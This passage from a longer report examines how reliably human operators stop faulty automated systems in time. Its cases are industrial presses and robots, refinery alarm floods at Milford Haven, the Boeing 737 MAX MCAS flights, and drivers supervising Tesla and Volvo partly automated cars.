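This is the stopping-time test expressed as a distance. After the allowance, the hand has 300 millimetres to travel, which takes 0.15 seconds at the assumed speed. The press has to stop within that time, but even someone waiting with a finger on a button for an expected signal needs about 0.2 seconds to react, so the time would run out before the press began to slow.

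If the press had no curtain and a colleague had to see the hand go in and hit the emergency stop, one second would be a quick response. The total response time would then be 1.13 seconds. Because the distance would now exceed 500 millimetres, the designer would be allowed to use the walking speed.

| | Detect and signal | Machine stops | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 0.02 s | 0.13 s | 428 mm |
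| Colleague with a button | 1.00 s | 0.13 s | 1,936 mm |

An operator cannot feed a press by hand from almost two metres away. The emergency stop button is still useful against slower dangers, such as a jammed conveyor, and it can limit an injury that has already begun.

The light curtain's distance is safe only if the hand moves no faster than assumed. Etherton reports that designers in the 1980s generally used either 1.6 or 2.5 metres per second, depending on whether the hand started from rest or was already moving, and that researchers could not always reproduce these values. At 2.5 metres per second, the hand in the example would travel 375 millimetres, instead of 300, before the press stopped.

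### What robot accident records leave out

The first death caused by a robot in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979. Layne (2023) reports in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* that a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running. Nobody found the worker for another 30 minutes.

Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched a national census of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots over 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power hit the worker. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The descriptions of 17 of those deaths included the type of work, and in 12 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The true totals are probably higher, because Layne searched by keyword and some descriptions were short.

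Maintenance is dangerous partly because it takes people inside the guards. For traditional industrial robots, Layne recommends precautions that do not depend on a colleague stopping the robot in time: keeping people out of the guarded area and, for non-routine work, shutting off all power and locking it out, usually with a padlock on the switch.

A 2015 death at a water bottling company shows how a worker can misjudge a machine that has already stopped. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* describes a driverless forklift that stopped and sounded an alarm when its sensors detected an obstruction. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator tried to pull a piece of plastic off the forks without putting the forklift into emergency-stop mode. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift automatically resumed work and its raised forks came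 down on the worker.

Pressing the emergency stop would presumably have saved the coordinator's life. But ISO notes that an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start. Locking out the power is the stronger measure. Etherton warns that another worker may restart the machine unless the person in danger controls the restart switch.

The injury records cannot show how often workers reach the emergency stop button or how often it works. Layne had no code for the emergency stop, only for the type of robot, whether it moved around, whether the description mentioned an arm or a cage, whether the robot struck the worker under its own power, and whether maintenance was under way.

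A much larger set of records has the same gap. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, examined 1,076 injury claims, about 85 percent of which involved only medical care or at most a week off work. They coded whether the robot was mobile, worked collaboratively with people, was caged and had power. In one of their examples, an employee reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch and the wheel ran over the employee's hand. They coded the vehicle as mobile, autonomous, uncaged and powered, so the statistics don't show that the employee was trying to use a safety control.

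The original descriptions often lack the detail needed to fill this gap. Each Ohio claim describes what happened in one to three sentences. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) studies 77 robot accidents that employers reported to the US workplace safety regulator between 2015 and 2022, and calls for more structured and detailed accounts. CDC also says injury data systems lack detail on how robot incidents occur.

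Successful stops are even harder to find. If a worker presses the button and a robot arm halts before hitting someone, there is no injury, claim or death certificate to count. No public register appears to record such cases, so nobody can calculate how often people stop industrial robots in time. The small number of deaths does not show that emergency stops usually work, because fences and light curtains may have prevented most of the accidents.

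A Polish study by Dźwiarek, *An Analysis of Accidents Caused by Improper Functioning of Machine Control Systems* (2004), collected data on about 700 workplace accidents and traced 144 of them to the operation of a machine. Faults in the control system caused 54 of the 144, and 41 percent of these were serious, compared with 7 percent of the rest. In 58 percent of the control-system cases, the machine lacked a safety function that might have prevented the accident, most often one that checked whether a guard was closed or a person was in the danger zone.

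Workers had made mistakes in all the accidents that Dźwiarek analysed, including poor responses to sudden events. Dźwiarek concluded that designers should treat such mistakes as normal. This advice is sensible because the machine's unexpected behaviour provoked most of the mistakes, and a startled worker would have to find the emergency stop button.

### The one-in-ten operator

Faults in chemical plants and power stations often develop more slowly than faults in a press. An operator in a control room may have ten minutes or an hour to respond to an alarm, so engineers count the operator's response as a partial safeguard in their safety calculations. They usually assume that the operator fails to respond correctly about one time in ten.

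The figure is common in *layer of protection analysis*, a method that treats each safeguard as a separate barrier and multiplies their chances of failure. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an explosion is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years. If the operator actually failed half the time, it would be once in 2,000 years.

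*Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, uses a one-in-ten chance that an operator will fail to take a simple, well-documented action when there are clear signs that it is needed and ten minutes to respond. This is the lowest figure in the handbook's range for that situation, which runs up to certain failure. Engineers also generally require an alarm that does not depend on the equipment whose failure it reports, a written procedure, and an operator who has practised it. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the operator and the other barriers is valid only if they fail independently. If a single faulty sensor both causes the upset and silences the alarm, the operator should not be counted as a barrier.

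The one-in-ten figure is therefore a convention that applies under certain conditions, not a measured average for control rooms. It can be too pessimistic for an easy task with plenty of time. Laboratory experiments on vigilance suggest that attention declines, so the figure can also be far too optimistic, particularly when an operator has watched a reliable plant for hours.

Under the common "30-minute rule" for nuclear plants, used in Germany, Britain and other countries, automatic systems must be able to control an accident for roughly the first half hour without help from the operators. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets minimum times to allow for operators to act, which are longer for rarer accidents, and adds time for each control the operator has to work. Operators may act earlier under either approach, but the designer can't count on it when arguing that the plant is safe.

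### How crews performed in simulators

Simulator tests avoid the problem of the missing denominator because researchers plant the failures and know how many there were. One of the most useful is the International HRA Empirical Study. Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how often people make errors. Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through accidents in a simulator at Halden in Norway, while separate teams of analysts tried to predict how the crews would do. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, began publishing the results in 2009.

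In one simulated accident, a tube burst inside a steam generator and let radioactive water leak from the reactor's cooling circuit into the steam system. The crews had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. In the basic version, the usual radiation readings pointed to the leak, and 13 of the 14 crews isolated the generator within the researchers' 20-minute limit. In the harder version, a steam pipe broke at the same time and the radiation readings did not reveal the burst tube. Only seven crews met a longer limit of 25 minutes, and the slowest took about 45 minutes.

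In another fault, a relief valve did not close fully although its indicator showed it as closed. None of the seven crews given this fault ordered a backup valve shut within five minutes.

| Planted failure | Crews that missed the limit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Burst tube, clear readings, 20 minutes | 1 of 14 | 7% |
| Burst tube, readings masked, 25 minutes | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| Valve wrongly shown as closed, 5 minutes | 7 of 7 | 100% |

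The operators were licensed professionals in every case. The first result fits the one-in-ten assumption, though with 14 crews the true failure rate could plausibly be anything from well under 1 percent to about 34 percent. The other two results are much worse, but the researchers had deliberately removed the clear signs that action is needed, which are among the assumption's conditions. These results therefore don't refute the assumption, but they do show how much the one-in-ten figure depends on the instruments.

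The Halden results fit an older set of estimates less well. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in a handbook written for the NRC, estimated that the chance of a crew still not having diagnosed an abnormal event is one in ten after 10 minutes, one in a hundred after 20 and one in a thousand after 30. They based these numbers largely on expert judgement. At Halden, half the crews in the harder version had not isolated the leak after 25 minutes. Isolating the leak takes some work after diagnosis, and Swain and Guttmann were describing more ordinary events, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

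The researchers chose the simulator's limits to compare crews, so missing one did not mean that the reactor would have melted. Every crew eventually isolated the leaking generator. As in other planted tests, the crews were probably more alert than they would be on an ordinary night shift.

### 275 alarms at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and started a fire in one of its units. Staff shut down most of the refinery but kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil down into lighter fuels. The unit exploded at 1:23 p.m., about five hours after the storm. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

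The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. During the upset, the outlet valve on one vessel had closed and stayed closed, while the control system showed it as open. The operators kept pumping liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel, which could not empty. The excess escaped through relief valves into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and filled a drum meant to catch small amounts of liquid. An outlet pipe from the drum broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited.

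The operators therefore had hours to respond, far more than the ten minutes on which the one-in-ten assumption is based. They knew from the start that the plant was disturbed, but not that the valve was shut, and the screens made it hard to find out. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the regulator's short summary, notes that the graphics gave no overview of the process. An overview could have let the operators compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out.

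In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Acknowledging them all would have taken most of their attention, and they also had to work out which ones mattered. HSE found that the excessive number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective.

Engineers call this an *alarm flood*. It usually begins when one fault upsets temperatures, pressures and levels across a plant, each with its own alarm. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide first published by an association of equipment users in 1999, classes fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes of a major upset as manageable. It classes more than 100 as excessive, and operators are then likely to abandon the alarm system. The rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes.

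A decade before the explosion, Swain and Guttmann estimated that an operator fails to act on a single alarm about once in 10,000 times, but misses an average of one alarm in four when more than 40 sound close together. These figures were again judgements, and the first seems very optimistic beside the one-in-ten convention, but it is hard to dispute that operators miss more alarms when many sound together. An extra alarm that helps an operator notice a fault on a quiet day can delay the operator during an upset, so a designer who adds alarms one at a time may never see the harm they do together.

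The alarms in the last 11 minutes cannot explain why the unit was still running after hours of trouble. HSE also lists "attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down" among the causes. The operators knew the unit was in trouble but had decided to carry on while they tried to bring it back to normal. Shutting down a cracking unit is expensive and restarting it carries risks, so the choice was not absurd at nine in the morning. It became harder to defend as the hours passed and the unit failed to settle. A rule fixed in advance, such as a shutdown if the flow out of a vessel did not recover within a set time, would have spared the operators that judgement during the upset.

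HSE's recommendations included making safety-critical alarms easy to tell apart from others and limiting the total number of alarms to what an operator can effectively monitor. HSE also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. ISO takes much the same position on emergency stop buttons.

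## Three Boeing 737 MAX flights with the same fault

Aircraft designers rely on operators more heavily than HSE advised for refineries, because trained pilots are already at the controls. On three Boeing 737 MAX 8 flights between October 2018 and March 2019, the pilots had to respond when a false sensor reading led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off. One flight landed safely, but the other two crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

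The flights come close to a natural experiment, since different crews faced the same system with the same kind of fault. Two of the flights used the same aircraft on consecutive days. But the third crew had a larger sensor error, and the first had an extra pilot in the cockpit.

### Why MCAS kept coming back

The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, traces it to the MAX's engines, which were larger than the previous model's. These engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if this angle gets too high. MCAS countered this push by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

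KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains how the original version worked:

1. With the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, MCAS took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the angle was above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down, for up to about ten seconds on these flights.
2. Normally the angle would then fall, and MCAS would return the stabiliser to where it had been.
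3. Pilots could interrupt MCAS at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which move the stabiliser either way.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS was ready to act again. If the sensor still showed a high angle, it pushed the nose down once more.

A faulty sensor keeps showing a high angle of attack even when the nose drops, so the cycle did not stop on its own. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If they reversed only part of the MCAS movement, the stabiliser moved further nose-down with every cycle.

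Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS either. This normally prevents a 737's stabiliser from trimming nose-down, but Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back.

The reliable way to stop MCAS was to use the two cut-out switches behind the thrust levers. Either one cuts power to the stabiliser's motor, which stops the stabiliser but leaves it where MCAS put it. This also disables the pilots' electric trim, the quickest way to move the stabiliser back, so they have to turn a wheel by hand instead.

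### 28 October 2018: Lion Air flight 43

Before this flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, engineers had replaced the left sensor with one that read 21 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at takeoff and ran for the whole flight of about 96 minutes. A warning also showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings disagreed.

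The captain compared the instruments, decided that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. While he was looking down for the handbook, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the control column was heavy. The captain noticed that the stabiliser moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After this happened three times, he treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots memorise a procedure, and used the cut-out switches.

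A few minutes later he restored the power, and the nose-down movements returned almost at once. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The trim first stopped 2 minutes and 22 seconds after the captain radioed that his instruments had failed. In KNKT's account, the dive came before that call, so the crew probably took well over two minutes to use the switches.

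The captain continued to Jakarta, partly because none of his three checklists told him to land at the nearest suitable airport. KNKT called the decision highly unusual. The captain recorded the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light in the maintenance log, but left out the stick shaker and the cut-out. He mentioned automatic trim "running to the wrong direction" in a separate report to the airline. The airline's safety department acknowledged that report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

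### 29 October 2018: Lion Air flight 610

The next crew took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. with the same false reading, stick shaker and disagreeing instruments. When the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which happened to disable MCAS for more than two and a half minutes. The flaps were then retracted, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed. The crew had no reason to connect the flaps with the nose-down movements, because neither the aircraft's flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS.

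MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The captain kept trimming the nose back up and held the stabiliser mostly between 5 and 6 units, on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down, while the first officer searched for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer began reading it 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the captain first asked for the steps that pilots should know by heart. Air traffic controllers kept interrupting with new headings. Like Knight's staff, the crew looked for a cause while the system kept running. The captain also sent for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger.

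Nobody identified a runaway stabiliser or cut the power. After countering the trim on and off for about eight minutes, the captain asked the first officer to take over. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for only ten. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer pulled with a force of up to 103 pounds (47 kilograms), but by then pulling could not hold the nose up. All 189 people on board died.

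### 10 March 2019: Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Just after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the times.

| Time since MCAS first activated | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds, to 2.1 units |
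| 0:14 | The captain trims up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 0:22 | MCAS activates again |
| 0:28 | The captain trims up for 9 seconds, interrupting MCAS |
| 0:38 | The crew cuts the power, with the stabiliser at 2.3 units |
| 0:43 | MCAS activates a third time, with no effect |
| 1:21 | The overspeed warning sounds |
| 1:56 | The first officer says trimming by hand is not working |
| By 3:11 | The crew restores the power and makes two brief trim inputs |
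| 3:21 | MCAS activates a fourth time and trims to 1 unit |
| 3:44 | The recording ends |

The first officer, who had only 361 hours of flying experience, suggested the cut-out, and it worked. But MCAS had already moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to a strongly nose-down position, so for the next two and a half minutes the crew had to pull on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms). US rules allow at most 75 pounds for a short time and 10 for a long time in certification tests of ordinary manoeuvres.

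The aircraft was also flying at more than 360 knots for part of this period, above its limit of 340. At such speeds the force of the air on the tail can make the trim wheel extremely hard to turn, which is probably why trimming by hand failed. The crew then restored the power, presumably to get the electric trim back, which let MCAS act again. All 157 people on board died.

### Why a faster stop was not enough

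| | 28 October | 29 October | 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sensors | About 21° | About 21° | Up to 59° |
| MCAS activations before the cut-out | At least 3 | More than 20, no cut-out | 2 |
| Time from first activation to cut-out | Probably over 2 minutes | No cut-out | 38 seconds |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

The Ethiopian crew used the switches much sooner than the crew that survived, but the outcome depended on how well each crew could control the aircraft afterwards. With the electric trim off, the 28 October crew could trim by hand, while the Ethiopian pilots could not undo the trim MCAS had already applied.

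The 28 October crew may also have had more spare attention. The first officer was flying, so the captain could watch the trim, and a third pilot could watch them both. On 29 October the captain flew and trimmed while the first officer searched for a checklist and answered the radio. This explanation is plausible, but crews with different training might have divided the work differently.

### What certification assumed about pilots

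To have the MAX approved, Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It rated this failure "major", a less serious class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are for the system's design, procedures and training.

The NTSB found that the rating relied on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise unwanted trim, act immediately to reduce the forces on the column, and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if the trim continued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond immediately.

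One benchmark was a US rule that an airliner must remain controllable after its trim has moved for three seconds at the normal rate. Boeing included an MCAS movement of that size among the failures it assessed. On the accident flights, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds without interruption. The captains began trimming against it after about 11 seconds on 29 October and 14 seconds in Ethiopia.

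Boeing also tested full MCAS movements in a simulator, and pilots could recover by pulling on the column, without using the cut-out switches. But the tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop and the column grow heavy, but they didn't have to deal with a stick shaker or warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

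The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. The alerts were a milder form of the alarm flood at Milford Haven, and they drew the crews' attention to the wrong problem. The first alerts concerned airspeed and altitude, so it was natural for the crews to start with the airspeed checklist.

The fault also looked different from the runaway Boeing expected pilots to recognise. Boeing told investigators that pilots would recognise "continuous" nose-down trim, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. A separate function on the 737 also often moves the stabiliser automatically during normal take-offs and climbs, so a turning trim wheel does not necessarily mean anything is wrong.

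The NTSB asked the FAA to require that safety assessments of the MAX and other US-certified airliners cover all the alerts a failure can produce. It also called for better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show which action to take first. In a joint study in 2002, the FAA and the industry had already warned that methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

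### Crew performance, design and training

Investigators have disagreed about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. The Ethiopian investigators named repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Flightradar24 reported that the US and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. NTSB (2023) said the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, former NTSB member John Lauber likewise said that investigators should have looked more fully at why the crew "failed to take meaningful action".

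The flight records partly support this criticism. The Ethiopian crew let the speed build up and made only two brief trim inputs after restoring the power, although a longer one would probably have recovered some of the lost trim. The first officer on Lion Air flight 610 was unfamiliar with a checklist that pilots partly memorise. KNKT found repeated mentions in his training records of difficulties handling the aircraft, which the airline's extra briefings had not solved.

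KNKT also judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed did not work on Lion Air's aircraft, because Boeing's software provided it only to airlines that had chosen an optional display. KNKT thought the crew of 28 October would most likely have reported the alert if it had appeared, which would have led engineers to the faulty sensor.

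These criticisms are compatible. Better handling might have saved either aircraft, but a design that depends on pilots also has to work for those who are tired, startled or less able. Lauber's word "meaningful" is a little unfair to a crew that found the right switches in 38 seconds. The stronger argument against the design is that the crew used those switches and still did not regain control.

Training alone did not reliably solve the problem. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instruct pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines recorded that it had made the change. The Ethiopian crew used the switches but later turned the power back on, when the nose was still heavy and trimming by hand had failed.

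Regulators had in effect let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to stop MCAS. After the second crash, they grounded the MAX worldwide while they and Boeing made changes to the aircraft. The grounding lasted about 20 months, according to Flightradar24.

### Why three flights give no general rate

One of the three crews landed safely, but this is very weak evidence of how often pilots would stop a fault like this. Even if the crews had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 percent to about 91 percent.

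The three flights were also not a random sample. Investigators examined two of them because they crashed, and the third because the same aircraft crashed the next morning. Without that crash, the only record of the successful stop on 28 October might have been a remark about trim in an airline's internal files.

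## Drivers supervising partly automated cars

People supervising a partly automated car often have only seconds to respond and few have trained for it, whereas the 737 MAX crews were professionals who had minutes. Most of these cars are Level 2 on a scale from the standards body SAE International. A Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without waiting for a warning. At Level 3, drivers may do other things until the car asks them to take over.

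Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. If the car is heading for a stopped lorry, switching Autopilot off does not remove the danger, so here a driver stops the system in time by braking or steering early enough to avoid the crash.

### The US investigation of Autopilot

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. The inquiry, EA22002, covered about two million cars and closed in April 2024. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). They set aside 489, mostly because there was not enough data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use.

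Of the other 467 crashes, 211 were frontal collisions with something in the Tesla's path. In another 145, the car lost its grip, usually on a wet road, and in 111 the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer. All 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, were frontal collisions.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports, for 109 frontal collisions where investigators could measure it, how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact.

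| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The driver cannot use all of this time to react, because the car also needs time to slow down. At 70 miles per hour (31 metres per second), a car braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 70 metres to stop. At full speed it would cover that distance in 2.2 seconds, so a driver who first sees a stationary obstacle five seconds ahead has about 2.8 seconds to notice it, decide and press the brake. That is tight but feasible for someone watching the road. In the 19 crashes with at least ten seconds of warning, drivers going at that speed would have had at least about 7.8 seconds.

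Most drivers did not use the time they had to respond. In 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all. These groups must overlap, so at least 60 percent neither braked nor steered before the last second.

In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it. The drivers in the crashes NHTSA studied had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, but those requirements evidently did not ensure that drivers were watching the road.

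A takeover can also fail when the driver switches off the automated steering by accident. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer disengaged but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering it. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own off, whereas other makers' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

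None of these figures shows how often drivers intervene in time, because accident records leave out most drivers who braked soon enough. The 82 percent is a share of drivers who crashed, and the share among all drivers who met a similar hazard could be tiny.

Even the number of crashes is uncertain, because Tesla mostly receives automatic data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police involve airbags. The investigation still shows that some drivers fail to act even when they have plenty of time, so slow reflexes cannot be the main explanation.

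### The MIT study of everyday Autopilot use

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), an earlier study of ordinary driving, Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot disengaged, leaving the driver in control. They identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them and judged from the recordings that the driver had responded in time in every case.

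Slashdot's *MIT Study* breaks down a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations. Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 percent of them and responded promptly in 4.5 percent. The remaining 4.9 percent fell under "other", and no driver was slow or missed the problem.

The researchers started from disengagements, so their sample, like any log of interventions, left out drivers who overlooked a hazard and kept Autopilot on. This made failures unlikely to appear, and the perfect score over thousands of cases is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

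The data also contained no crashes, but there were probably too few miles to expect any. The cars covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8 percent) on Autopilot, and US police record roughly one crash per half a million miles driven.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* raises further objections. Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article, is an open critic of Fridman, but his objections are mostly sound. Some participants drove MIT's cars after a background check, a review of their driving record and more training than a typical buyer receives. Others were Tesla owners. The researchers recruited them partly through online forums, and they may have driven carefully to make the car look good in the study.

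Fridman and colleagues acknowledged that their sample had no teenage drivers and that problems might emerge over longer periods. They also suggested that Autopilot's imperfections helped keep drivers alert, since people who often see a system make mistakes learn where it is weak. If so, vigilance could decline as the system improves. The Drive quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users who had grown complacent. In *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*, Loveday (2021) reported that later research with MIT data found drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on.

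The MIT study still helps balance the evidence from the crash files. Its drivers met a tricky situation at least once every 13 miles or so on Autopilot, and none of those situations ended in a crash, so successful takeovers must be very common. But most of the takeovers were early, and nobody knows how many of the situations would have caused harm if the driver had done nothing.

### Volvo drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

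Researchers at Volvo Cars avoided both problems by placing the hazard themselves. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports that 21 of 76 drivers on a test track crashed into an obstacle while looking at it. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same drivers' movements moment by moment.

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that appeared to drive itself, while a safety driver secretly controlled it from the back seat. The car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes at up to 70 kilometres per hour. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. Participants could also have glimpsed the object from the top of a rise about 11 seconds before reaching it. The Volvo did not brake or give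 a warning.

The researchers had told all 76 participants that the system had limits, such as objects in the lane, and that the driver had to intervene. Sixty had received classroom training. Drivers who looked away too long got reminders during the test. These measures kept people's eyes on the road, and all but one participant looked ahead continuously for the last two seconds.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed (30 percent), as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26 percent), a difference well within chance. The crash rate was almost the same for the inflatable car as for the rubbish bag, so indifference to hitting a bag does not explain the crashes.

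About a third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked. 95 percent said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. They had noticed the object but had not decided to act, much as Knight's staff saw the unwanted positions and left the router running.

Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may be more inclined to say they had relied on the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association.

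Because the researchers planted the hazard, the experiment gives a stop rate for this one situation. Fifty-five of 76 drivers, or 72 percent, avoided the obstacle. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be from about 61 to 82 percent. This cannot be taken as the rate on real roads, because the participants knew they were in a study, had an experimenter in the car and met no other traffic. The car also could not detect the obstacle, whereas a real system would avoid many obstacles by itself.

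*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a simulator to compare supervising a partly automated car with driving manually. People made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, and closer to a collision, when they were supervising. Most responded to hazards proactively when they drove themselves, which suggests that supervising makes drivers slower to act.

### How long drivers take to take over

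*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of *takeover time*, the time a driver needs to resume control after a request or a hazard. The studies had 4,556 participants and reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. For Level 2 systems, the mean was 2.14 seconds.

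Many of the studies tested the same variable in two versions, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to estimate how much each one mattered.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
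| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. Drivers take over more slowly with a longer time budget because people often take more time when they have it. Average takeover times were 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. The slowest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A driver who takes a long time to take over may therefore have been able to act sooner.

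Participants were a second faster once they had already been through a takeover in the experiment. This effect is more worrying on the road, because a driver facing a real emergency may never have practised a takeover. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and the people in them knew that researchers were testing them. The averages are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how long ordinary drivers take to respond.

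### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A group of drivers can have a short average takeover time even if some of them take over too late. Suppose 95 of 100 drivers take over in two seconds and the other five need 12, for an average of 2.5 seconds. In a second group, every driver takes between three and four seconds. If a hazard leaves seven seconds to take over, five drivers in the first group fail and none in the second group do, even though the second group is slower on average.

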